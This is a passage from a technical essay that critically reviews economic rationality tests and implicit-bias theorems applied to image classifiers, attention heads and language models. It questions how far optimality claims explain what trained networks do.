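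This is weak evidence against gradient descent. The two alternatives overlap, because one gradient step from zero is already a vote in which similar examples count for more. The researchers had also filled each prompt with the texts most similar to the query, and they measured agreement with a version of nearest neighbours that gave every example in the prompt an equal vote. That version always chose the most common label in the prompt, so a model that tended to repeat that label would agree with it, whether or not the model's attention worked like a nearest-neighbour search. Other behavioural evidence favours gradient descent. Narnoli and Surdeanu cite a 2025 study in which Zhou and colleagues found that unusual examples influence language models more than expected ones do, as they would if the models learned from their errors.

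A more basic difficulty is that an account of how a network fits a new rule may explain little of what examples do for a language model that already knows the task. GPT-4o-mini classified 92% of film reviews correctly whether the prompt contained one example or thirty, while nearest neighbours improved from 68% to 73%. The model could already recognise a favourable review, so the prompt only had to indicate that this was the task. In the regression experiments, the rule was new in every prompt and the examples were the only source of information about it, so the account may still be correct for those experiments.

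## Image classifiers as rationally inattentive decision-makers

Economists can test for optimisation without looking inside the decision-maker. Pattanayak and Krishnamurthy (2021), in *Rationally Inattentive Utility Maximization for Interpretable Deep Image Classification*, applied one of these tests to image classifiers and concluded that they behave like people who maximise utility but find information costly to acquire.

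### Choices that no utility function can explain

Revealed-preference theory began as a theory of what shoppers buy. Suppose apples cost 1 and pears cost 2, and a shopper spends 4 on two pears. Two apples would have cost only 2, so the purchase reveals a preference for two pears over two apples. If the prices are then swapped and the shopper spends 4 on two apples, that purchase reveals the opposite preference. No utility function that rises with the amount of fruit can explain both purchases.

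In general, write pᵗ for the prices on occasion t and xᵗ for the bundle bought. Bundle xᵗ is revealed preferred to xˢ if xˢ cost no more at those prices, and strictly preferred if it cost less. The generalised axiom of revealed preference, which *Revealed Price Preference* (2018) sets out, forbids any cycle of such preferences that includes a strict one. In 1967 Sydney Afriat showed that a utility function can explain a finite list of purchases exactly when there are numbers Uₜ and positive numbers λₜ such that, for every pair of occasions,

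Uₛ ≤ Uₜ + λₜ pᵗ·(xˢ − xᵗ)

Here Uₜ is the utility of bundle t, and λₜ is the value of a little more money on that occasion. The requirement that more is better is essential, because a shopper who is indifferent between all bundles could buy anything.

### Decision-makers who pay for information

In 2015 Andrew Caplin and Mark Dean extended the theory to rationally inattentive people. Such people choose how to investigate the state of the world before they act, weighing expected utility against the cost of investigating. This cost can take almost any form, such as the mutual-information cost that leads to the logit rule.

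An analyst sees how often each action occurs in each state. For decision problem k, let pₖ(x, a) be the probability of state x and action a together, and pₖ(x|a) the probability of x given a. The choices fit the model exactly when they meet two conditions. The first, "no improving action switches", is that for all actions a and b

Σₓ pₖ(x|a) uₖ(x, a) ≥ Σₓ pₖ(x|a) uₖ(x, b)

In other words, the person could not gain by always taking b in place of a. The second, "no improving attention cycles", is that there are costs cₖ such that, for all problems j and k,

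Σₓ,ₐ pₖ(x, a) uₖ(x, a) − cₖ ≥ Σₐ max_b Σₓ pⱼ(x, a) uₖ(x, b) − cⱼ

This means that a decision-maker facing problem k could not do better, net of investigation costs, by switching to the investigation used in problem j and making the best use of its results.

Caplin and Dean treated the utilities as known, since an experimenter can pay people according to a stated scale. Pattanayak and Krishnamurthy inferred both the utilities and the costs, which makes the conditions much easier to meet.

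### Twenty networks as twenty decision-makers

The classifiers sorted small colour photographs from the CIFAR-10 collection into ten classes, such as cats, ships and trucks. Pattanayak and Krishnamurthy used five architectures and three learning-rate schedules, which halved the rate every 20, 30 or 40 epochs (passes through the training data). For each combination, they tested 20 networks together, trained for 10 to 200 epochs in steps of 10. They treated the true class as the state, the network's label as the action, and each network as a separate decision-maker.

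One test gave each network its own utility function, and another gave all 20 the same one. Every combination passed both tests. The table shows the margins, which are the largest amounts by which all the inequalities could hold at once, adjusted for the size of the utilities. The ranges cover the three schedules.

| Architecture | Margin with separate utilities (× 10⁻⁴) | Margin with a shared utility (× 10⁻⁴) |
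|---|---|---|
| LeNet | 30.3 to 38.0 | 4.7 to 5.1 |
| AlexNet | 32.1 to 40.6 | 3.2 to 4.6 |
| VGG16 | 96.4 to 119.8 | 4.0 to 4.4 |
| ResNet-50 | 126.2 to 132.3 | 2.8 to 3.8 |
| Network-in-Network | 108.3 to 149.1 | 3.4 to 5.6 |

(The paper's text attributes the high average margin to LeNet and AlexNet, but its own figures show the reverse.)

Pattanayak and Krishnamurthy describe these margins as large, but the scale has no obvious meaning. Their only reference point is a margin of zero, for a set of classifiers that give every label the same probability whatever the picture. They acknowledge that a single network always passes the test, just as a line can always be fitted through one point, but they consider the test informative for several networks.

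### What would fail the test

As stated, neither test can fail. If every outcome has a utility of 1 and all the costs are equal, every inequality holds with equality. Pattanayak and Krishnamurthy exclude utilities of zero, but not this indifferent decision-maker. A pass can therefore be informative only if the margin is positive.

With separate utilities, almost any data give a positive margin too. Write qₐ(x) for pₖ(x|a), the mix of true classes among the pictures that network k labels a, and let

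uₖ(x, a) = 2qₐ(x) − Σ_z qₐ(z)²

This is a standard formula for rewarding accurate forecasts. For pictures labelled a, its average value is Σₓ qₐ(x)². Switching the label to b lowers the average by Σₓ (qₐ(x) − q_b(x))², so the first condition holds. For the second condition, let cₖ be the average of Σₓ qₐ(x)² over all of network k's labels. Each network then has zero net utility with its own information, and the same calculation shows that it cannot get positive net utility from another network's information. Shifting and rescaling the utilities brings them into the permitted range.

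The argument does not depend on how the networks work or whether they were trained. The margin is positive unless two labels in one network carry exactly the same information about the true class, or every label in one network carries the same information as some label in another. Untrained networks would therefore normally pass too, though probably by a smaller margin.

Even a classifier that is usually wrong can pass the test. Suppose that cats and dogs are equally common, but 80% of the pictures that a network labels "cat" are dogs, and 80% of those it labels "dog" are cats. The formula gives a utility of 0.92 for labelling a dog "cat" and −0.28 for labelling a cat "cat", so the network counts as rational, with a preference for wrong labels. Scrambling the labels of all 20 networks in the same way would not change either margin, because scrambling the utilities to match would preserve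 every inequality.

The shared-utility test is stricter, but only because of its first condition. It gives each network its own sensitivity λₖ to a common cost. If Uₖ is network k's expected utility, the second condition becomes

Uₖ − λₖcₖ ≥ Uⱼ − λₖcⱼ

This inequality always holds when cₖ = Uₖ² and λₖ = 1/(2Uₖ), since the left side then exceeds the right by (Uₖ − Uⱼ)²/(2Uₖ). The information costs, which are supposed to make this a model of rational inattention, therefore rule nothing out.

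The first condition can fail, for example if one network labels pictures correctly and another swaps cats and dogs. But it holds whenever the pictures given each label include more of that class than of any other. The label "cat" would meet this requirement if the pictures given it were 30% cats, 25% dogs and smaller shares of everything else. Almost any classifier that had learned the task moderately well would satisfy the condition, whatever its mechanism.

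### How economists measure power

Economists have long worried about tests that are too easy to pass. Beatty and Crawford (2011) point out in *How Demanding Is the Revealed Preference Approach to Demand?* that a pass may be strong support for the theory or a sign that the test is so undemanding that "almost anything goes".

One remedy is to calculate how often random choices would pass the tests. *A Frequentist Approach to Revealed Preference Analysis* (2022) traces this idea to Gary Becker, who in 1962 considered consumers who choose at random, and to Stephen Bronars, who in 1987 measured how often the tests catch such consumers. *Revealing Choice Bracketing* (2020), which studies whether people make related decisions separately or together, reports that random choices would pass one of its tests 43% of the time, another 9%, and a stricter combination only 0.05%. Allowing two errors raises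 the 9% to 41%.

Beatty and Crawford use Reinhard Selten's measure of predictive success, which is the share of observed behaviour that passes a test minus the share of all possible behaviour that would pass. Both shares are 100% for the separate-utility test, so its score is zero.

Pattanayak and Krishnamurthy did not report a comparable baseline. Untrained networks, networks trained on shuffled labels, and classifiers of a very different kind, such as nearest neighbours, would be more useful comparisons than random labels. They might also show whether the margin measures anything beyond how informative a classifier's labels are. Differences in informativeness alone could explain why the three newer architectures had larger margins with separate utilities. Random labels would probably make the shared-utility test look powerful, because 20 networks labelling pictures at random would rarely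 fit one utility function with a positive margin, but nobody doubted that trained classifiers do better than chance.

### Trucks and ships

Pattanayak and Krishnamurthy also interpret the utilities themselves. Many utility functions pass the test and, as they say, all of them explain the data equally well. They therefore select the "sparsest", which has the smallest total utility for a given sum of squares. The resulting functions give utility only to correct labels. For VGG16 on the first schedule, the utility was 170.69 for trucks and 1.43 for ships, and they conclude that the network gives about 100 times more priority to classifying trucks correctly. The other two schedules give a very different picture:

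| VGG16 | Truck | Ship | Cat | Horse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | 170.69 | 1.43 | 33.67 | 26.21 |
| Schedule 2 | 11.90 | 145.99 | 297.61 | 229.80 |
| Schedule 3 | 17.09 | 20.28 | 11.11 | 110.60 |

Although the overall scale of a row is arbitrary, the order of the utilities within it should be meaningful. Trucks have the highest utility of the ten classes on the first schedule, the lowest on the second and the third lowest on the third. The dataset contains the same number of pictures of each class, and it is hard to see why halving the step size every 30 epochs instead of every 20 would lower the utility of trucks.

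The first condition shows why the numbers can vary so much. If only correct labels have utility, and d_truck and d_ship are the utilities for trucks and ships, the label "ship" has to satisfy

p(ship | "ship") d_ship ≥ p(truck | "ship") d_truck

If 90% of the pictures labelled "ship" are ships and 0.5% are trucks, d_truck can be up to 180 times d_ship. The more accurate the network, the less its choices restrict the utilities, and a perfect classifier would be compatible with any positive values. Choosing the sparsest solution adds to the problem, because it favours a few large utilities over many equal ones. The utilities are therefore poor evidence of a network's priorities.

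### Predicting accuracy under noise

The study's best evidence is a prediction about networks not used to fit the model. Pattanayak and Krishnamurthy added Gaussian noise to the training pictures, with variances from 1.0 to 2.0 in steps of 0.1, and inferred a utility function for each network. To predict the result at an intermediate variance such as 1.05, they averaged the two neighbouring utility functions and calculated the best behaviour given the inferred costs. They then trained networks at the ten intermediate variances to check the predictions.

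The error in the predicted accuracy for a class, averaged over the ten variances, was at most 5.9 percentage points. The average error over all classes ranged from 2.7 points for ResNet-50 to 4.1 for VGG16. The paper describes this as predicting with "accuracy exceeding 94%", which makes the result sound better than it is, because if a network recognised 60% of cats, an error of 5.9 points would be about a tenth of the accuracy being predicted.

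A much simpler method is to average the accuracies themselves. If a network recognised 70% of cats at variance 1.0 and 66% at 1.1, the natural guess for 1.05 is 68%. Pattanayak and Krishnamurthy rejected interpolating the networks' weights as intractable, but they did not compare their method with interpolating accuracy. The two methods may even be nearly equivalent. With only two networks and a target halfway between them, some weighted average of the two networks' own results always solves their optimisation problem, as long as each label remains the best choice under both utility functions, though many other solutions usually exist. Without that comparison, the successful predictions show that accuracy changes fairly smoothly with noise, but not that the economic model explains why.

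### A test with the utility known in advance

Caplin, Martin and Marx (2025), in *Modeling Machine Learning*, remove much of this freedom by using the training loss, with its sign reversed, as the utility. They trained networks to detect pneumonia in 112,120 chest X-rays, about 1.3% of which were labelled as showing the disease. When a network gave an X-ray a score *a* between 0 and 1, the loss was −β log *a* if the X-ray showed pneumonia and −(1 − β) log(1 − *a*) if it did not. They set β to 0.7, 0.9 or 0.99 and, for each value, averaged the scores from 400 training runs.

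The first condition now makes a definite prediction. If the probability of pneumonia is γ, the best score is

βγ / (βγ + (1 − β)(1 − γ))

With β = 0.99, for instance, an X-ray with a 10% chance of showing pneumonia should score 0.92. The scores followed this formula closely. This is a real success, because an inaccurate or overconfident network would not have matched the formula, but it shows only that training achieved part of its stated objective.

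The researchers then tested two theories of what the networks learn. According to the first, training picks the best option from a fixed set of things a network could learn. If so, networks trained on a given loss should do at least as well on that loss as networks trained on another. Instead, the networks trained with β = 0.7 did best on all three losses after the researchers converted the scores to suit each one. On the loss with β = 0.99, they scored 0.01365, against 0.01370 for the networks trained on it. The difference is tiny, but the researchers could reject the theory with p = 0.001.

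The second theory adds a cost of learning, so a network may pass up better information if the cost is too high. The data were consistent with this theory. As evidence that the test had power, Caplin and colleagues note that the data would have failed it if they had matched the three sets of predictions to the three losses in any other order. But there are only six possible orders, so a random one would have passed about 17% of the time. The result was also close, with the exact inequalities holding in only 53% of random resamples of the data. The support for costly learning is therefore modest, and less convincing than the rejection of the first theory.

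Caplin and colleagues call the inferred costs "pseudo-costs" because these need not correspond to computing time or any other real resource. In *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026), a similar cost covers optimisation difficulties, regularisation, limited capacity and anything else that makes informative predictions harder to obtain. A cost that broad is mostly a name for whatever made one way of training work better than another.

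The distinction between learning and choosing is still useful. Engineers often give a rare disease more weight in training because missing it is worse than a false alarm. Autor, Caplin and colleagues (2025) argue in *Misaligned by Design* that this weighting correctly changes how a classifier chooses but can reduce its incentive to learn. In the pneumonia experiment, an engineer who cared about the loss with β = 0.99 would have done slightly better by training with β = 0.7 and converting the scores afterwards.

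### Rewards and planners

All these tests assume that the decision-maker is rational, at least once costs are included. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show that behaviour reveals little about preferences without that assumption. They explain behaviour using a reward function and a planner, a rule that turns rewards into actions. For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner produces that behaviour from that reward function, such as one that ignores the reward and always acts the same way.

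A commuter who always takes the train might value trains and choose well, dislike trains and reliably choose the worst option, or act from pure habit, with no reward involved. All three explanations fit everything the commuter does, so observing more journeys does not help distinguish them. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows what the person would do in every situation.

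We cannot use simplicity to choose the right explanation, even though two of these seem contrived. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's complexity by the length of the shortest program that produces it. Every explanation must contain enough information to reproduce the behaviour, and the contrived ones need almost nothing more. A realistic account of someone's desires and biases is likely to be longer. Reversing the signs of both the reward and the planner also adds very little length, so we cannot even use simplicity to establish whether the commuter likes trains.

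These results are partly informal because program length depends on the programming language. Choosing a language because it makes the realistic explanation the shortest would assume the conclusion. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that inferring a reward requires "normative assumptions" about the reward or the planner that observation alone cannot supply. In the pneumonia study, the known loss largely served as such an assumption. Pattanayak and Krishnamurthy assumed a rational planner but left the utilities free, which is why a network that mislabels cats can be described as having utilities that favour mislabelling them.

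### Inferring what a small recurrent network optimises

Chalk, Tkacik and Marre (2021), in *Inferring the function performed by a recurrent neural network*, recovered rewards under strong assumptions. They simulated networks of spiking neurons and treated each neuron as a decision-maker. The neurons maximised the network's average reward minus λ times the information each neuron's activity carried about its inputs. This "coding cost" is the mutual-information cost from rational inattention.

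In one example, eight neurons earned a reward when exactly two of them fired in response to one input, or exactly six in response to another. The method recovered this rule from the network's activity alone, without assuming any particular form for the reward. The inferred reward was then used to predict how the neurons would adapt when one input became rarer or some cells were removed. With enough data, these predictions closely matched networks that had been optimised again under the new conditions.

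For a network of n neurons with no outside input, the inferred reward has an explicit formula:

r(σ) = nλ Σᵢ log[p(σᵢ | other neurons) / p(σᵢ)] + constant

Here σ lists which neurons are firing. The same logarithm makes any choice rule with positive probabilities optimal under rational inattention. The formula therefore gives a reward for any network whose neurons update by sampling in the assumed way, including one that nobody optimised. The coding cost makes the reward unique, but this is not evidence that the network optimises anything.

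Predictions under new conditions provide a better test, as a second example shows. Chalk and colleagues arranged 12 neurons in a ring and rewarded them when exactly four neighbours fired together. Here they approximated the network's behaviour with a simpler formula, and had to assume something about the form of the reward. They tried three assumptions. All gave a reasonable fit to the true reward, but only two correctly predicted how the network would respond to a higher coding cost. The one that failed was that the reward depended only on the total number of active neurons.

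The researchers simulated these networks and optimised them for the same rewards they later recovered. They warn that the method could mislead if a real network is only approximately optimal. Its predictions also require the network to readjust fully after a change. The number of possible states doubles with each added neuron, so larger networks require assumptions like those in the ring example.

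### Language models

Jain and Krishnamurthy applied the separate-utility test to agents built on language models. In one example, an agent using LLaMA rated texts on six levels of hate speech. From 200 pairs of true levels and answers, they inferred a utility function that was highest for correctly identifying the most toxic texts. They acknowledged that trivial utilities can pass the test, so they chose the function with the largest margin. But the construction that gives image classifiers a positive margin also gives these agents one, so the result does not support their conclusion that the agents are rationally inattentive. The 200 pairs are also divided among 36 possible combinations of true level and answer, which is fewer than six per combination on average.

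Other researchers have used tests that language models can fail, such as giving them explicit budgets to divide among goods. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) reports that models look rational in some narrow domains and "fragile in others", and that the results depend on the prompt, the model and its version. It adds that the classical theory assumes a single agent choosing from explicit budgets, while many of these tests treat the wording of a prompt as a budget. If rewording the prompt changes the inferred preferences, the utility function describes the model and the prompt together, and may not apply to the same model in another setting.

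## Problems that training imposes without stating them

A large network can usually fit its training data in many ways, all with the same loss. Implicit bias is the training algorithm's tendency to reach a particular one of these solutions. In some cases, researchers have proved that this solution also solves a second optimisation problem that nobody wrote down.

An optimality reading of this kind has a causal basis, which the softmax identity lacks. The parameters solve the unstated problem because a particular algorithm moved them there, and another algorithm might have moved them somewhere else. (The attention layers that learned to take one gradient step also owed this to training, but there the step was simply the lowest point of the loss.)

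### The widest margin

Take a classifier with two weights, w₁ and w₂, and no bias term (a constant added to the output). It labels a point x positive if w·x is above zero. The training data are two positive examples at (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the loss is exponential:

ℓ(w) = exp(−w₁) + exp(−w₂)

This loss never reaches zero, but it approaches zero as the weights grow in any direction that keeps them both positive, such as (1, 0.1) or (1, 1). The classifier's decisions depend only on the direction.

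Gradient flow is gradient descent with infinitely small steps. Here it gives dw₁/dt = exp(−w₁), so exp(w₁) rises at a constant rate of 1, and

w₁(t) = ln(t + exp(w₁(0)))

The same formula holds for w₂. Suppose training starts from (3, 0), where the boundary between the two labels passes through the second example. The weights are (3.40, 2.40) at time 10 and (4.79, 4.62) at time 100. The gap between the weights shrinks, and their direction tends to (1, 1) from any starting point.

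The direction (1, 1) maximises the margin, which is the distance from the boundary to the nearest example. The loss contains no term for the margin, yet in this run the margin rises from 0 to 0.58 at time 10 and 0.69 at time 100, and its limit is 0.71.

Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved the general result. Suppose that some w classifies every training example correctly, and flip the signs of the negative examples so that "correct" always means w·xₙ > 0. The loss can be any smooth decreasing function with an exponential tail, such as the logistic loss. Then, from any starting point and with a small enough fixed step size, gradient descent gives

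w(t) = ŵ log t + ρ(t)

where ŵ is the shortest vector with w·xₙ ≥ 1 for every example, and ρ(t) stays bounded for almost all datasets. The vector ŵ points in the direction with the widest margin. An older method, the support vector machine (SVM), computes it explicitly.

The exponential tail produces this result. Once the weights are large, the examples nearest the boundary have exponentially larger gradients than the others, so they alone determine the direction in which the weights grow.

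Convergence is usually very slow, although the symmetrical example doesn't show this. If the first example moves to (2, 0) and training starts from zero, then w₁ = ½ ln(4t + 1) and w₂ = ln(t + 1). The ratio w₁/w₂ is 0.5 in the widest-margin direction, but training has only brought it to 0.60 at time 1,000 and 0.55 at time 1,000,000. Over that period the loss falls a thousandfold, while the error in the ratio only halves. Soudry and colleagues prove that, for almost all datasets, the error in direction shrinks roughly like 1/log t, while the loss shrinks like 1/t. A real training run may therefore stop well short of the solution the theorem describes.

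Changing the algorithm changes the unstated problem. On the same two examples, a method that raised both weights at equal speed would tend to a ratio of 1 instead of 0.5. Soudry and colleagues also tried Adam, a popular method that adjusts the step size for each parameter. After two million passes through a small dataset, it had not converged to the widest-margin direction, although gradient descent had. They cite follow-up work showing that losses with heavier tails do not lead to that direction either. Adding a bias term b in the usual way also changes the problem, because the algorithm then minimises ‖w‖² + b² instead of ‖w‖².

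The theorem also explains why a classifier's loss on new examples can rise during training while its error rate falls. If the weights keep growing, the classifier becomes more confident about the new examples it gets wrong, so its loss on them rises even while the direction of the weights improves. Soudry and colleagues saw this in an image classifier trained on CIFAR-10. Between epochs 50 and 4,000, its loss on held-out pictures rose from 0.52 to 1.18, while its error rate fell from 12.4% to 8.9%.

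That classifier was a deep network, and their theorem covers deep networks only in special cases, such as training a single layer. According to *Position* (2026), Lyu and Li extended the result in 2020 to homogeneous networks, in which multiplying all the parameters by a constant multiplies the output by a power of that constant. Softmax attention is not homogeneous, since doubling a head's queries changes its attention weights by different factors.

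The theorem is also hard to apply to language models. It has a version for the cross-entropy loss that they use, but that version assumes the model can fit the training data perfectly. Most texts could continue in several ways, and engineers normally stop training while the loss is well above zero, so nothing drives the weights to grow forever.

### Margins between tokens

Tarzanagh, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers as Support Vector Machines*, found a margin problem inside attention. They consider one attention head that reads n texts, each labelled +1 or −1. Token t of text i has vector xᵢₜ, the query is zᵢ, and a single matrix W combines the query and key matrices, so the token's score is xᵢₜ·Wzᵢ. A fixed linear readout turns the head's output into a prediction. A token's usefulness is how strongly the prediction would favour the correct label if that token had all the attention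 weight.

The head outputs an average, so the loss is lowest when the most useful token in each text has all the weight. Softmax never gives a token exactly zero weight, so training can only approach this by pushing the scores further and further apart. The matrix W grows without limit, and the question is again in which direction. The candidate answer is the solution of

minimise ‖W‖ subject to (xᵢ,best − xᵢₜ)·Wzᵢ ≥ 1 for every other token t in every text i

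where ‖W‖² is the sum of the squared entries. This is the margin problem again, but it separates useful tokens from other tokens instead of separating two classes of example.

For example, suppose two texts share one query z, and each contains a useless token at (0, 0). The useful token is (1, 0) in the first text and (0, 1) in the second, and the readout adds the two entries. Only the vector w = Wz matters, and the useful token in the first text has attention weight 1/(1 + exp(−w₁)). For large w₁ the slope is close to exp(−w₁), so w behaves much like the weights of the earlier classifier and tends to the direction (1, 1). The exponential comes from the softmax, which is why the theorems of Tarzanagh and colleagues allow even a linear loss.

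Their most general theorem shows that the matrix with the lowest loss among all those no larger than R approaches the margin solution in direction as R grows. It doesn't cover gradient descent, for which they need stronger assumptions. One theorem about gradient descent assumes that the first step favours the most useful token in every text and that later steps keep doing so. Another shows that training may converge to a different margin solution if it starts close enough to that solution. The tokens this solution selects need only be more useful than their closest competitors, so the head can settle permanently on second-best tokens.

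The result also depends on whether training adjusts W directly or adjusts the query and key matrices separately, as real transformers do. In the second case, the sum of the singular values of W replaces ‖W‖ in the theorem, which favours matrices of low rank. If the query and key matrices are large enough, the head can compute the same functions either way, but training imposes a different unstated problem. Tarzanagh and colleagues proved this for the sequence of size-limited solutions, but they support it for gradient descent only with experiments.

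Those experiments used small random problems, often with five texts of five tokens each. Over 500 instances per setting, gradient descent selected the most useful tokens more often when the token vectors had more dimensions, and almost always when they had enough. With a non-linear readout, trained heads often divided their weight among several tokens, so the researchers added a second component to their formula to account for the proportions. In the larger dimensions, the formula's average correlation with the trained matrix was above 0.99. However, the formula took the selected tokens and their final weights from the trained head, and the researchers excluded runs in which some weights were neither clearly zero nor clearly positive. The high correlation supports their account of W's form, but it does not show that anyone could predict which tokens a head will select.

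These results are for models much simpler than a language model, which has many heads and layers and trains its readout along with everything else. Tarzanagh and colleagues list extensions to these features as open problems. An earlier paper, *Max-Margin Token Selection in Attention Mechanism* (2023), gives a partial analysis of training attention and readout together in a simpler model. In that model, the best tokens are those that would give the final classifier the widest margin. *Optimizing Attention with Mirror Descent* (2024) extends the token-selection results to a broader family of algorithms that includes gradient descent.

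### Training that lowers entropy

In the previous setting, concentrating the weights on one token reduced the loss. *Gradient Flow Polarizes Softmax Outputs towards Low-Entropy Solutions* (Varre, Rofin and Flammarion, 2026) shows that training can concentrate the weights even when the loss does not require it.

The model keeps only the last step of an attention head, the weighted average β = Σⱼ sⱼvⱼ. The weights s are the softmax of scores a, and training adjusts both the scores and the value vectors freely. The loss is log(1 + exp(−β*·β)), which is low when the output has a large component in a fixed direction β*. Any weights, including equal ones, could make this loss arbitrarily small, given long enough value vectors.

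Let uⱼ = β*·vⱼ measure how far value j points in the right direction, and let ū be the average of these numbers under the weights s. Gradient flow then gives

duⱼ/dt = γ‖β*‖² sⱼ

daⱼ/dt = γ sⱼ(uⱼ − ū)

where γ = 1/(1 + exp(β*·β)) shrinks as the loss falls. (The paper prints both equations with a minus sign, but the loss requires a plus.) The second equation is the "advantage" formula for backpropagation through a softmax. It raises the score of any token whose value is better than average. The first equation improves a token's value faster if the token already has more weight. Each effect strengthens the other, so a small initial lead grows.

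Varre and colleagues prove that if the scores start equal and the uⱼ start different, the weights converge to the single token with the highest initial uⱼ. For two tokens, the equations can be solved. In the table, β* has length 1, and u starts at 0.05 for one value and −0.05 for the other.

| Weight on the favoured token | Entropy of the weights | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.11 |
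| 0.90 | 0.33 | 0.004 |
| 0.99 | 0.06 | 0.000002 |

Most of the concentration happens after the loss has almost vanished. As with margins, the final approach is extremely slow.

This is consistent with the theorem that softmax weights maximise expected score plus entropy, which holds in every row of the table. In the third row, for example, the two scores differ by 2.2, and the weights that maximise that sum at temperature 1 are 0.9 and 0.1. The forward pass takes the scores as given, whereas training changes them.

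The entropy problem therefore does not imply that a model "wants" to spread its attention. In this model, the loss allows the weights to stay spread out, yet training drives their entropy to zero. Nor does this imply that the model "wants" low entropy, because with squared error in place of the logistic loss, γ vanishes so quickly that the weights generally stop changing before their entropy reaches zero.

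Varre and colleagues also trained two-layer transformers to complete a pair of tokens that had appeared earlier in the text, and counted the attention heads that put over 90% of their weight on the first token when there was nothing to complete. Such heads were consistently more common when the attention weights were positive and had to sum to one. In another experiment, every token in a text revealed the correct class, so a classifier could have used all of them. But changing a single token often reversed the prediction of a softmax transformer with one layer and one head. The effect weakened as the researchers added heads and layers.

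A final experiment compared two language models of 7 billion parameters, one with softmax attention and one that applies a sigmoid to each score separately. The softmax model's attention was much more concentrated. This agrees with the theory, but the formulas alone could produce a similar difference. For two tokens with scores of 10 and 5, softmax gives the first 99.3% of the total weight, while the sigmoid gives it 50.2%, because the sigmoid of each score is close to its maximum of 1. A better test would compare the spread of the scores themselves, or track that spread during training.

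The theory also treats scores and values as free parameters. In a real transformer, the same few matrices produce them for every token in every text, so a change that helps one text affects all the others.

### When softmax weights are the best possible

Training doesn't always favour extreme attention weights. In *Statistical Advantage of Softmax Attention*, Duranthon, Marion and colleagues (2025) study a task in which the best weights reflect the uncertainty about which token is relevant. Each text is a list of random vectors, or tokens, and the answer is the dot product of the token at a hidden position with a hidden direction v*. In one version, that token is also shifted along a second hidden direction, k*, which gives a clue to its position.

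For Gaussian tokens, applying Bayes' rule to this clue gives a softmax over the tokens. Up to scaling constants, the probability that token j is relevant is proportional to exp(c k*·xⱼ), where c grows with the strength of the clue. A head with scores c k*·xⱼ and values v*·xⱼ therefore outputs the posterior mean of the answer, so softmax attention can reach the lowest possible expected squared error on this task.

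Chedid's Bayesian reading of attention had to assume a hidden source and a suitable prior. Here the researchers built the hidden source into the data, and the head must learn both directions. A head with random parameters would not compute the posterior mean. The training objective is squared error on the answer and has no term for the position, but minimising it makes the head infer the position.

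Softmax is the best rule here because the odds between two tokens are exponential in their dot products with k*. Linear attention does considerably worse. In a second version of the task, the relevant token is always the one with the largest dot product with k*, so softmax can reduce the error to zero by making its scores very large. Duranthon and colleagues' formula for linear attention gives errors of about 0.43 for texts of 3 tokens, 0.66 for 10 and 0.93 for 100. Always answering zero would give an error of 1. Other tasks can favour other rules, as Sagitova and colleagues found with their Bayes-softmax.

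These theorems concern the lowest point of the expected loss, which training might not find because the loss has other local minima. The researchers leave a full proof of convergence to later work, but their simulations suggest that training from a random start does reach the lowest point. They also calculated the error for limited data, using a standard but non-rigorous method from statistical physics. In that case softmax is no longer optimal, but it still had lower error than linear attention in every setting they tested, and it gets closer to the optimum as the data increase. The model has no learned query, because the same clue identifies the relevant token in every text.

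### When no regulariser fits

Margin results encouraged the broader hope that gradient descent always picks a solution that minimises some simple quantity. This is true for linear regression, where gradient descent on squared error, starting from zero, converges to the shortest weight vector that fits the data. Gunasekar and colleagues conjectured in 2017 that, for networks that multiply two matrices, gradient descent minimises the sum of the singular values of the product.

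Razin and Cohen (2020), in *Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning May Not Be Explainable by Norms*, give a small counterexample. The task is to fill in a 2 × 2 matrix whose top-left entry x is missing:

[x 1; 1 0]

The usual matrix norms are all smallest at x = 0. The network represents the matrix as a product of two or more trained matrices. Razin and Cohen prove that if these start out balanced in size, the determinant of the product never changes sign during gradient flow. With common random initialisations, the determinant is positive half the time.

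A positive determinant forces x to grow. The determinant is x times the bottom-right entry, minus the product of the other two entries. As training fits the data, those two approach 1 and the bottom-right entry approaches 0. When the bottom-right entry reaches 0.01, x must be about 100 or more to keep the determinant positive. If the loss goes to zero, x goes to infinity, and so does every norm of the matrix. Razin and Cohen also observed this growth in experiments with ordinary gradient descent.

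They suggest that low rank describes the outcome better. With x at 100 and the bottom-right entry at 0.01, the second row is a hundredth of the first, so the matrix has rank 1. But every matrix that fits the data exactly has rank 2, and training only approaches rank 1 as x grows. They found a similar tendency towards low rank in networks that multiply larger arrays of numbers, which correspond to a type of non-linear network.

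Vardi and Shamir (2020), in *Implicit Regularization in ReLU Networks with the Square Loss*, rule out far more than norms as the quantity that training implicitly minimises. They note that Li and colleagues had already formally refuted the 2017 conjecture. They study a single neuron that outputs max(0, w·x), with training inputs (3, −1, 0), (4, 2, 0) and (0, g, g) and target outputs 16, 18 and 0. The weights (5, −1, s) fit perfectly for every g and every s ≤ 0, but the s that gradient flow from zero reaches depends on g. It is 0 when g is 0, near −0.04 when g is 1, and near −0.21 when g is 5. The third input pushes the third weight down early in training, until the neuron's output for that input drops to zero and the weight stops moving.

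Suppose training always picked the solution with the lowest value of some function R(w). All of these end points would need the same value of R, since training chose each from a set that also contained the others. Vardi and Shamir rotate and rescale the example to prove that R must be constant, except possibly at w = 0. So no nontrivial function of the weights alone can describe the neuron's implicit bias exactly.

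The shortest-weights description still holds approximately. If gradient flow from zero fits the data, the resulting weights are provably at most twice as long as the shortest weights that fit. In the paper's own example, (5, −1, −0.21) is less than 0.1% longer than (5, −1, 0). The description is exact for a neuron whose output always rises with its input. The paper's impossibility theorem applies to squared error, so it does not conflict with the margin theorems for exponential and logistic losses.

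Vardi and Shamir suggest that a regulariser R might instead depend on the training data as well as the weights. They point out that the choice of R must then be restricted, because one could otherwise define R to be 0 for the weights that gradient flow returns on those data and 1 for all others. This R would fit every possible outcome, just as one can define an objective that any brick maximises.

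## The older dispute over what an optimality claim explains

Decades before the first transformer, economists, biologists and psychologists were arguing about whether an optimality claim explains anything when the thing it describes does no optimising. They also disagreed about how to stop a theorist from choosing the objective to fit the facts.

### Leaves, billiard players and firms

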